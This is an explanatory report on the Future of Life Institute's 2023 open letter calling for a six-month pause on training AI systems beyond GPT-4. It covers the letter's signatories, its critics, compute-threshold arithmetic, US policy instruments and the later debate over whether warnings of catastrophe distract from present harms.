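# The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter and the policy recommendations that followed it

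## The Future of Life Institute, GPT-4 and US AI policy in March 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially artificial intelligence. In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, it asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Three weeks later it published a paper with seven policy recommendations, including outside audits, controls on computing power and liability for harm. No leading laboratory paused, but several of the recommendations reappeared in some form in later American proposals and laws.

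### The organization behind the letter

Five people founded FLI in 2014: the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychology researcher; and Victoria Krakovna, who later became a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who ran it at first, according to FLI's *About us* page. FLI's stated mission is to steer powerful technologies toward benefiting life and away from extreme risks, and it has campaigned on nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and general AI.

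Most of the institute's money came from two donors. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 for research grants in AI safety, and the first round of grants funded 37 projects. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave cryptocurrency that press reports valued at about $665 million. Among smaller donors, the foundation Open Philanthropy lists four general-support grants from 2017 to 2020, totaling $626,000.

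Buterin's gift meant that FLI hardly had to raise funds. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) gives an income of about $10,000 for the year and spending of $4.4 million on its own activities, with the endowment covering the difference. Staff work on US advocacy took 5% of that spending, or about $220,000, which was half the share for advocacy in the European Union. So just before the letter, FLI was rich but small, and its lobbying experience was mostly in Brussels. It had pressed since 2021 for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models such as GPT-3, and it says it was instrumental in getting them included.

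The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has grown a good deal since 2022. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 show spending of $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. The 2022 figure has no line for grants, so the fair comparison is between $4.4 million in 2022 and $19.5 million, excluding grants, in 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 revenue came from one related body, the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director.

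According to its *Finances* page, FLI takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work), and Buterin has no role in its decisions. But two people who have donated to FLI have had ties to AI companies. Musk co-founded OpenAI at the end of 2015. Tallinn, a past donor who still sits on FLI's board, led an early investment round in Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Neither tie shows that a donor shaped the letter, though critics soon brought up Musk's.

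FLI had used an open letter before. Its *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) grew out of a conference in Puerto Rico, and Galef (2015) announced it on 11 January of that year in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. In the letter, FLI called for more research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". FLI did not ask anyone to stop anything, which made the letter easy to sign. The signatories included all three founders of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia.

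Two years later, FLI gathered researchers at Asilomar in California and drew up the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Principle 5 is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Principle 20 is that advanced AI could transform the history of life on this planet, so people should prepare for it and handle it with the care and resources that such a change demands. FLI quoted this passage in the 2023 letter. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018.

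How much this supported the call for a pause is debatable. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, presented the pause as following from a view that FLI shared with over 5,000 "leading scientists" who had signed at Asilomar or afterwards. FLI's own breakdown gives lower figures, with 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others. The principles also do not set out when a developer should stop or who would decide, so a researcher could consistently have signed them in 2017 and refused to sign the pause letter in 2023.

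### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, to collect feedback on its strengths and weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022). The bank UBS estimated from outside web traffic data that it had perhaps 100 million monthly users by the end of January, as Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years, according to the think tank ITIF (2023).

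Microsoft had put about $3 billion into OpenAI since 2019 and announced a further $10 billion deal in January 2023. On 7 February it unveiled a version of its search engine, Bing, that ran on OpenAI's technology. At the launch, which Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* covers, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". Speaking of Google, he told an interviewer, "I want people to know that we made them dance." *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023) described Google as being on a "code red" since ChatGPT's launch. Google presented its own chatbot, Bard, in the same week as the new Bing, and a factual error in Bard's promotional video wiped more than $100 billion off the company's market value.

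A few weeks later, FLI warned of an out-of-control race between laboratories. Nadella was talking about search, where Google held around 93% of the market and Bing slightly over 3%. Competing for search users is not the same as competing to train ever larger models, but by early 2023 the two were hard to separate because a better model was the main thing either company had to offer.

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, and Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, described it as part of the same heated competition. It could take in images as well as text. On a simulated bar exam it scored 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of human candidates, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the bottom 10%. However, its results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) were uneven. It got the top mark on the school-leaving exam in biology but two out of five in English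 literature, and its competitive programming rating was below the 5th percentile.

OpenAI warned that GPT-4 still sometimes made up facts and reasoned badly. Before its release, more than 50 outside experts tried to provoke harmful behavior from the model, and OpenAI used their findings in further training. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 then complied with requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but conceded that users could still get around the safeguards.

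OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or the hardware, data or computing power used to build it, citing competition and safety. FLI's letter then called for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", so its threshold was a model whose scale outsiders could only estimate.

### How developers train a language model, and what compute measures

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. To train one, developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability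 of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss and moves on to the next batch of text. For the largest models, this continues over trillions of tokens.

The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI therefore added a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge sample answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. According to OpenAI, GPT-4's capabilities seem to come mainly from the first stage, and the second did not improve its exam results. This is one reason why, in 2023, limiting large training runs looked like a way to limit what models could do.

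Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Compute is informative because loss falls with it along a smooth curve. OpenAI used the formula

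L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where L is the final loss, C is the compute, b is a negative number and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Its researchers fitted the curve to small models, none of which used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and from it they predicted GPT-4's final loss soon after the training run began. The prediction was accurate. If b is −0.05, close to what OpenAI researchers had found for earlier models, then ten times the compute takes about 11% off the removable part of the loss. The gains are steady but expensive, and each generation of models has needed far more hardware than the one before.

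Fears about AI concern what models can do, which is harder to predict than their loss. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems. The forecasts were mostly right, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Other abilities surprised OpenAI's researchers. In one test, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

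Compute is also a rough measure of a model's ability because better data and algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Extra computation while the model is in use adds ability that the training total leaves out. Compute appeals to regulators because a developer knows the approximate figure before training starts, when there is no model to test, and because it depends on chips and data centers that an inspector can count.

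### American rules in March 2023

In March 2023, an American company could train an AI model of any size without getting the federal government's permission or even notifying it. Congress had passed no statute on powerful AI models. General laws still applied. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and employers were as liable for discriminating with software as for discriminating in person. But these laws applied once a product reached people, and they gave no agency authority over training runs.

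The White House had published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. It set out five principles for automated systems: they should be safe and effective, they should not discriminate, they should respect privacy, people should know when a system is making decisions about them, and people should be able to turn to a human instead. The Blueprint was aimed at systems that decide on loans, jobs or medical care, and it was explicitly non-binding.

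In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, issued its *AI Risk Management Framework*. Congress had ordered the framework in a 2020 statute, but its use is voluntary. NIST organized risk management under four headings (govern, map, measure, manage), set no minimum standard, and left each organization to decide how much risk to tolerate. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took part in the consultations and says it stressed extreme risks and general-purpose systems. In a passage close to the idea of a pause, NIST advises that where a system presents catastrophic risks, development and deployment should cease safely until people can manage those risks. NIST could not enforce this advice, and it left developers to judge which risks were catastrophic.

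The only binding federal rules aimed at advanced AI were export controls. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring a license to sell the most powerful AI chips, or equipment for making advanced chips, to China. Companies that break these rules face fines, and individuals can go to prison. The controls showed that Washington was willing to regulate computing power, but they restricted what Chinese buyers could get and did not limit training in the United States.

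### Promises, consultations, orders and statutes

Proposals like FLI's can end in several kinds of government or company action, which differ greatly in legal force.

The weakest is a company's voluntary promise. It needs no legislation and can take effect the same day, and a company that values its reputation may well keep it. But usually no one can enforce it, and the company can drop it when a competitor pulls ahead. Some enforcement may be possible if a company tells the public one thing and does another, because the FTC may treat that as deception.

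In a consultation, or request for comment, an agency asks the public questions. Companies, campaigners and private citizens reply, and the agency may then write a report, propose a rule or do nothing. The consultation doesn't require anyone to change anything, but it shows that officials are considering an idea and lets the idea's supporters put their views on the record.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It binds them without a vote in Congress, but it can place duties on private companies only under powers Congress has already granted, and it cannot create a new budget. The next president can cancel it with a signature. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, lasted less than fifteen months.

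Agencies can also issue regulations, as the Commerce Department did for chips. A regulation legally binds companies, but a statute must authorize it, and a court can strike it down if it exceeds that authority. In most fields the agency must first publish a draft and consider comments, which often takes a year or more.

A statute is the strongest of these instruments. Congress can use one to create and fund an agency, require licenses, or let injured people sue, and the statute stays in force until Congress repeals it or the courts overturn it. Statutes are hard to pass because both chambers must approve the same text, the president must normally sign it, and most bills need 60 of the 100 Senate votes to get past a filibuster. A bill that has only been introduced has no legal force, and most bills never come to a vote.

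FLI wanted the laboratories to pause voluntarily. If they refused, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium, which in the United States would have required a new statute or a president willing to interpret an existing one broadly.

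## What the letter said and who signed it

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s letter, is short, with about 600 words of argument and five footnotes. FLI begins by claiming that AI systems that rival human intelligence can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". As evidence, it cites twelve books and papers, along with two press interviews in which the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind acknowledged risks or urged caution. It then complains that nobody is doing the careful planning the Asilomar principles called for, while laboratories are locked in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control.

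This argument depends mainly on the race between developers. If the only problem were that developers don't understand their models, a careful developer could slow down alone. In a race, it would lose ground to a less careful one, so all of them have to stop together. FLI made this point in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the date on the letter. It believed that the laboratories would themselves like a pause but felt pressure to carry on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

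FLI then asks four questions that invite the answer no. The first two, about harms that people could already picture in early 2023, are whether people should let machines fill their sources of information with propaganda and falsehoods, and whether they should automate every job, even the satisfying ones. The other two, about machines that did not yet exist, are whether people should build nonhuman minds that could one day outsmart and replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilization. FLI concludes that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, and that developers should build powerful systems only once there is good reason to expect positive effects and manageable risks.

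FLI then quotes OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on how the company meant to approach artificial general intelligence. The essay said that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and that the most advanced developers might also need to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows. FLI responds, "We agree. That point is now."

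The quotation is accurate, but OpenAI was proposing something milder. A limit on the rate of growth still allows each new model to be bigger than the last, whereas FLI wanted no models more powerful than GPT-4 to be trained for six months. OpenAI spent much of its essay arguing for the release of steadily stronger models so that society could adjust gradually, and it held that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable. It acknowledged that an accelerating, unsafe race might lead it to change its release plans, and it wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run.

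FLI then calls on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories can't arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Work on existing models could continue. FLI did not define "more powerful" or explain how anyone would verify compliance. Kahn (2023) pointed out both gaps in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* on the day the letter became news. In the FAQs, FLI suggested a threshold of training compute but gave no number.

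During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, under audit by outsiders. Developers would also work with policymakers on at least seven things:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- provenance and watermarking, both to tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models
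- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy"

The letter gives each of its seven governance proposals only a phrase, and FLI developed most of them in its April policy paper. None of them depends on a pause. A legislature could pass a liability law, for example, while laboratories continued training. A person could therefore sign the letter because they supported these proposals, even if they thought the pause was a poor idea.

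### "Safe beyond a reasonable doubt"

FLI wants the protocols to ensure that any system following them is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Prosecutors have to prove guilt to that standard in criminal trials; here, in effect, developers would have to prove safety. FLI claims in a footnote that there is "ample legal precedent". Its one example is a principle of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, that AI systems should function appropriately and not pose "unreasonable safety risk".

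"Unreasonable risk" is a weaker test than "beyond a reasonable doubt." It concerns how much danger people should accept, so a product with some known danger can pass if the danger is small or the benefits are large, as cars do. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" concerns how sure someone has to be. Suppose testers think it 80% likely that a new model's risk is below the level a regulator has set as acceptable. A regulator who goes by the balance of the evidence could find that risk reasonable, but the model would fail FLI's test because a one-in-five chance of being wrong is surely a reasonable doubt. FLI may have meant to require proof beyond reasonable doubt that the risks are not unreasonable, but the footnote would still support only the easier part of that test, that the risks not be unreasonable.

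The OECD principle isn't law either. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) described the principles as "not legally binding". FLI's footnote uses the word "require", but in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) the member governments recommend the principles. The current wording, which the OECD revised in 2024, also covers security risks and keeps the word "unreasonable".

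FLI's standard is also hard to reconcile with its premise. If even the people who build these systems can't understand or predict them, nobody was likely to write protocols within six months that would remove reasonable doubt about their safety. FLI does not explain in the letter what should happen if the protocols aren't ready by then. It conceded in the FAQs that the wider work of coordination would "undoubtedly take longer".

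### Drafting, release and false names

FLI's staff wrote the letter. According to the FAQs, they consulted AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, as well as the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign it.

FLI dated the letter 22 March, but the public heard of it a week later. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the day of signing, and Kahn counted more than 1,100 names that morning. FLI had circulated the text under embargo, but someone shared it on social media early, and people added false signatures. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that these included China's president, Xi Jinping,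 and Yann LeCun, who had signed FLI's 2015 letter but not this one. FLI responded by checking each new signature, though in its FAQs it vouched only for the names at the top of the list.

Besides Bengio and Russell, the prominent genuine signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the neural network pioneer John Hopfield. FLI also reported signatures from over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. Few prominent signatories worked at the companies that would have had to stop. FLI's list of them includes three DeepMind researchers, one of them FLI's co-founder Victoria Krakovna, and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

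### How many people signed

Published signature totals range from about 1,000 to 50,000, mostly because they date from different times. After Kahn's 1,100, Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* gave more than 2,000 within days. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), from April, gave over 20,000. A PDF of the letter that FLI made on 5 May has 27,565, and in September FLI wrote of "more than 30,000". FLI's page for the letter showed 31,810 in August 2026, so about 87% of those signatures had arrived by early May 2023.

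Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put the total in *Why They're Worried* at over 50,000 less than two months after publication, far above FLI's own count both before and after. They may have used a figure for submitted names, before FLI removed false and duplicate ones, but neither they nor FLI explain the difference. FLI's count is safer to use, but it is still a count of people who filled in a web form. FLI's description of them in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) as "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders" can't be true of all of the roughly 30,000.

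### What the early signatories wanted

Struckman and Kupiec's paper, written for an MIT course in the spring of 2023, examined why people had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 responses (26%). They interviewed 21 of the respondents, and the rest filled in one of two online forms. The respondents lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

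Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed. Several thought a six-month pause was unrealistic or the wrong remedy, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn of. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

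A few did want the pause. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it would be wise for everyone to step back for a while. James Koppel, a software researcher, went further than FLI and considered any system more powerful than GPT-4 unsafe to develop. He reasoned that even a 1% chance of wiping out humankind would be too high.

Most of these signatories wanted the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a laboratory that slowed down could point to a public demand for it. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, and said that they would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy with publicity for the risks and for proposed regulation even if the moratorium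 failed.

They worried mostly about the present or the near future. They brought up misinformation, phishing, people's attachment to chatbots and the growing power of a few companies, and most mentioned job losses. Winfield was angry about the low pay and lack of psychological support for content moderators in poor countries. None thought the free market could handle AI alone, but they disagreed on what to do. Vardi and Phillip Isola, an MIT computer scientist, raised the idea of treating advanced AI like nuclear or biological weapons, while Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing.

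Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample is tiny and self-selected. People who answer a student's email about a petition probably feel they have something to explain, which could inflate the share with reservations. FLI had also personally approached many of the early signatories, and the thousands who later found the form on their own may have taken the pause more seriously. The interviews therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all signatories wanted a pause, but they show that even a prominent expert's signature is poor evidence of wanting one.

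### The authors whom FLI cited

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) is the first of the twelve references in FLI's letter. The linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major wrote it with the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. They criticized the rush to build ever larger language models, and the dispute over the paper contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru. All four rejected the letter within days of its release.

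According to ForkLog, Gebru complained that FLI had cited *Stochastic Parrots* for roughly the opposite of its message, because she and her co-authors count the claim that language models have "human-competitive intelligence" among the models' biggest harms. She has a point. FLI wrote that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". *Stochastic Parrots* supports the claim that large language models pose risks, but Gebru and her co-authors deny that the models have human-competitive intelligence.

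They also objected to how the letter described the danger. In a joint statement quoted by Fox Business, they agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary powerful digital minds. Bender told her Twitter followers that the risks were about the concentration of power in human hands, oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and to nature, and had never been about AI being too powerful. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the four trace the harms to "the acts of people and corporations" and ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor. In their view, talk of machines getting out of control lets the people who build and sell them avoid responsibility.

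Their last charge, which many others shared, was that the letter distracted from harms AI was already causing. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Sarah Myers West, who runs a research group on AI's social effects, argued in the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that a focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Within a few months, *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* summarizes and answers.

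In the FAQs, FLI responded to the concern about hype by saying it assumed AI could match the best humans at almost any task, and sooner than many had expected, but admitted it might be wrong. It said doubters still had reason to worry because existing systems could already do harm. In 2022, for instance, researchers had shown that a drug-design model could design new biochemical weapons. Asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms, FLI answered "Absolutely not". It listed discrimination, misinformation, economic concentration, effects on workers and environmental damage, pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and other measures against them, and called present and future risks "not mutually exclusive challenges".

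The letter only partly supports this. Two of its four questions are about propaganda and job losses, but it does not mention discrimination, working conditions or the environment. One of its references, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), argues that the harms of existing AI can worsen other threats to humanity's survival, so work on those harms also reduces the threats. The letter cites the paper in a footnote but does not make this argument itself.

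The letter's supporters and critics agreed on more than their quarrel suggests. Winfield, who signed it, and the *Stochastic Parrots* authors, who condemned it, were both concerned about exploited workers. A few months later Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden White House in February, publicly quoted a policy working group's view that both present harms and uncertain future hazards needed urgent attention (VentureBeat, *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*).

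### Testing the distraction claim

FLI's reply shows that FLI cared about present harms, but not whether warnings of catastrophe make other people care less about them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on this question, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

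They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how serious these would be and, in the second and third experiments, how likely they were within ten years. If the distraction claim is right, people who had just read about extinction should rate the immediate harms lower than the control group did.

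On the whole, the headlines about extinction didn't distract people from AI's immediate harms. As intended, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment they also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points. The corresponding rise in the third was smaller and could have been chance.

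In the second experiment, one result favored the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement in the third experiment, with more people and more questions for each, and found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The earlier result is therefore weak evidence for distraction.

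Participants in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Campaigners have since found something similar. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. FLI's first two questions were probably better suited to the general public than its last two.

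However, Hoes and Gilardi tested only part of what the critics claimed. Their participants read five headlines once, answered immediately, and could rate every danger highly. Legislatures and foundations, by contrast, have limited time and money, and Myers West was talking about regulation and enforcement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

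The limited evidence on institutions is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models, and the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute a new $1.1 million grant five months after the letter. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk were about catastrophic dangers or closely related subjects, while the fourth covered all of democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness.

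## The proposed six-month pause and what happened instead

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave three descriptions of the systems it wanted to stop. It called them "more powerful" than GPT-4 in the letter and "larger" in the first answer of the FAQs, and it suggested a threshold of training compute only later in the FAQs.

These descriptions can pick out different models. A model's power becomes clear only in testing, which is too late for a rule about training. Size usually means the number of parameters, and a smaller model can outperform a larger one if its developer trains it on more text. Compute reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of text, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so compute is the most workable of the three.

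### A limit at GPT-4's compute

FLI's April policy paper contains enough to work out a number. There the Future of Life Institute reproduced an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, that GPT-4 took 7,000% more compute than GPT-3. An increase of 7,000% means 71 times as much. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so the limit would have been

71 × 3.1 × 10²³ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

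Epoch AI now estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the hardware OpenAI probably used and how long the training lasted. The two figures agree closely, but both come from Epoch, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Either would be a stricter limit than the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold at which President Biden's executive order later required developers to report their training runs.

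OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, which made the limit hard to police. Epoch estimates it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP but marks that figure as low-precision. It gives the same estimate for Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, and 2.2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Nobody outside the companies can say which of the three used the most compute. For some models, Epoch has to infer compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

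Even a company's own disclosure may not settle whether its model used more compute than GPT-4. The start-up Inflection AI reported that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Inflection had reported for its weaker previous model. Inflection may have found more efficient methods, or GPT-4 may have taken more compute than Epoch thinks. A laboratory that wanted to obey FLI's rule would have had the same difficulty comparing its model with GPT-4. One that wanted to evade the rule could have claimed that its new model was smaller than GPT-4, and only OpenAI, a competitor, could have contradicted it.

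A government could have avoided these problems by setting the limit at a fixed number of FLOP instead of referring to GPT-4. However, a fixed limit goes out of date as methods improve. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than half of GPT-4's total. It scores about 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, while GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scores 129. A limit set at GPT-4's compute would have allowed DeepSeek to train it. These improvements would hardly have mattered over six months, but a pause lasting years would have needed a limit that fell over time.

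### Objections to the pause

Many critics doubted that anyone could verify or enforce a pause. FLI answered that the pause concerned "a very small pool of actors" who could train such models. According to the policy paper, a model like GPT-4 needed thousands of specialized chips running for months, and few companies made or owned those chips. Inspectors could therefore plausibly have found the training runs. But in March 2023 there were no inspectors and no law authorizing inspections, and a verification system could hardly have been set up within the weeks in which FLI wanted the pause to begin.

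Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Reuters in early April that asking one particular group to pause would not solve the challenges. He said he did not understand who was supposed to stop, or whether every country would agree to it. His criticism was unfair to the letter, which asked for a pause that included all key actors, but it was better as a prediction. FLI could not make an unwilling laboratory join, and if only those sympathetic to the signatories had stopped, the pause would have been the partial one that Gates described.

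A related fear was that rivals, above all in China, would use the time to catch up. FLI replied that nobody "wins" by building a system that nobody can control, and that six months was too short for others to catch up. The second claim has held up fairly well. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for about a year after its release, even though competitors were free to train whatever they liked. The earliest Chinese model on Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is a version of GLM-4 from January 2024, which used a little over half of GPT-4's compute.

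But that evidence is about 2023. No model since GPT-4 has led the index for nearly as long, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A laboratory that paused alone for six months today would probably lose its lead, so this objection has become stronger.

Other opponents expected a burst of training after the pause. Chipmakers would keep delivering chips and researchers would keep finding better methods during the pause, so the laboratories could afterwards make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made in steps. The size of the jump depends on how fast training compute normally grows. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, which is a factor of √5, or about 2.2, every six months. If every laboratory returned to the old trend as soon as the pause ended, the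 first new models would use about 2.2 times the compute of the ones the pause had held back.

One objection to the pause was that companies would keep accumulating chips, then make a sudden jump in training compute when it ended. If available compute grew fivefold a year, the jump after six months would be about 2.2-fold, which is small compared with the 71-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. After a three-year pause it would be 125-fold, and the objection would be much more serious. Both figures assume that companies would keep buying chips they couldn't use for bigger training runs, and over three years many investors would presumably stop paying for them. FLI did not discuss the problem in its FAQs. Its best reply would have been that a jump is less dangerous if developers have spent the pause agreeing on safety rules, but that depends on whether six months is enough to agree on any.

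Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had warned about advanced AI for about two decades, refused to sign the letter because he thought FLI was asking for too little. In an essay for *Time* on 29 March 2023, he argued that making a superhuman AI safe could take decades of research, and that if anyone built one under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would track all sales of AI chips, lower the limit on training compute as algorithms improved, and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

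Few people accepted this program, but Yudkowsky's objection to a six-month pause doesn't depend on it. If the danger is that nobody understands how to control these systems, the pause should last until somebody does, however long that takes. FLI had at least made six months a minimum. It hoped the pause would help "channel the political will" for its wider proposals, and pointed out that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had already used the letter to press governments on its AI ethics principles. That is a reason to expect political benefits from asking for a pause, whether or not the pause would have made any system safer.

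FLI also had a precedent for a pause. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers paused those experiments for about seven months, until scientists at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on safety precautions that increased with the risk of the experiment. FLI credits the conference with opening the way to huge progress in biotechnology.

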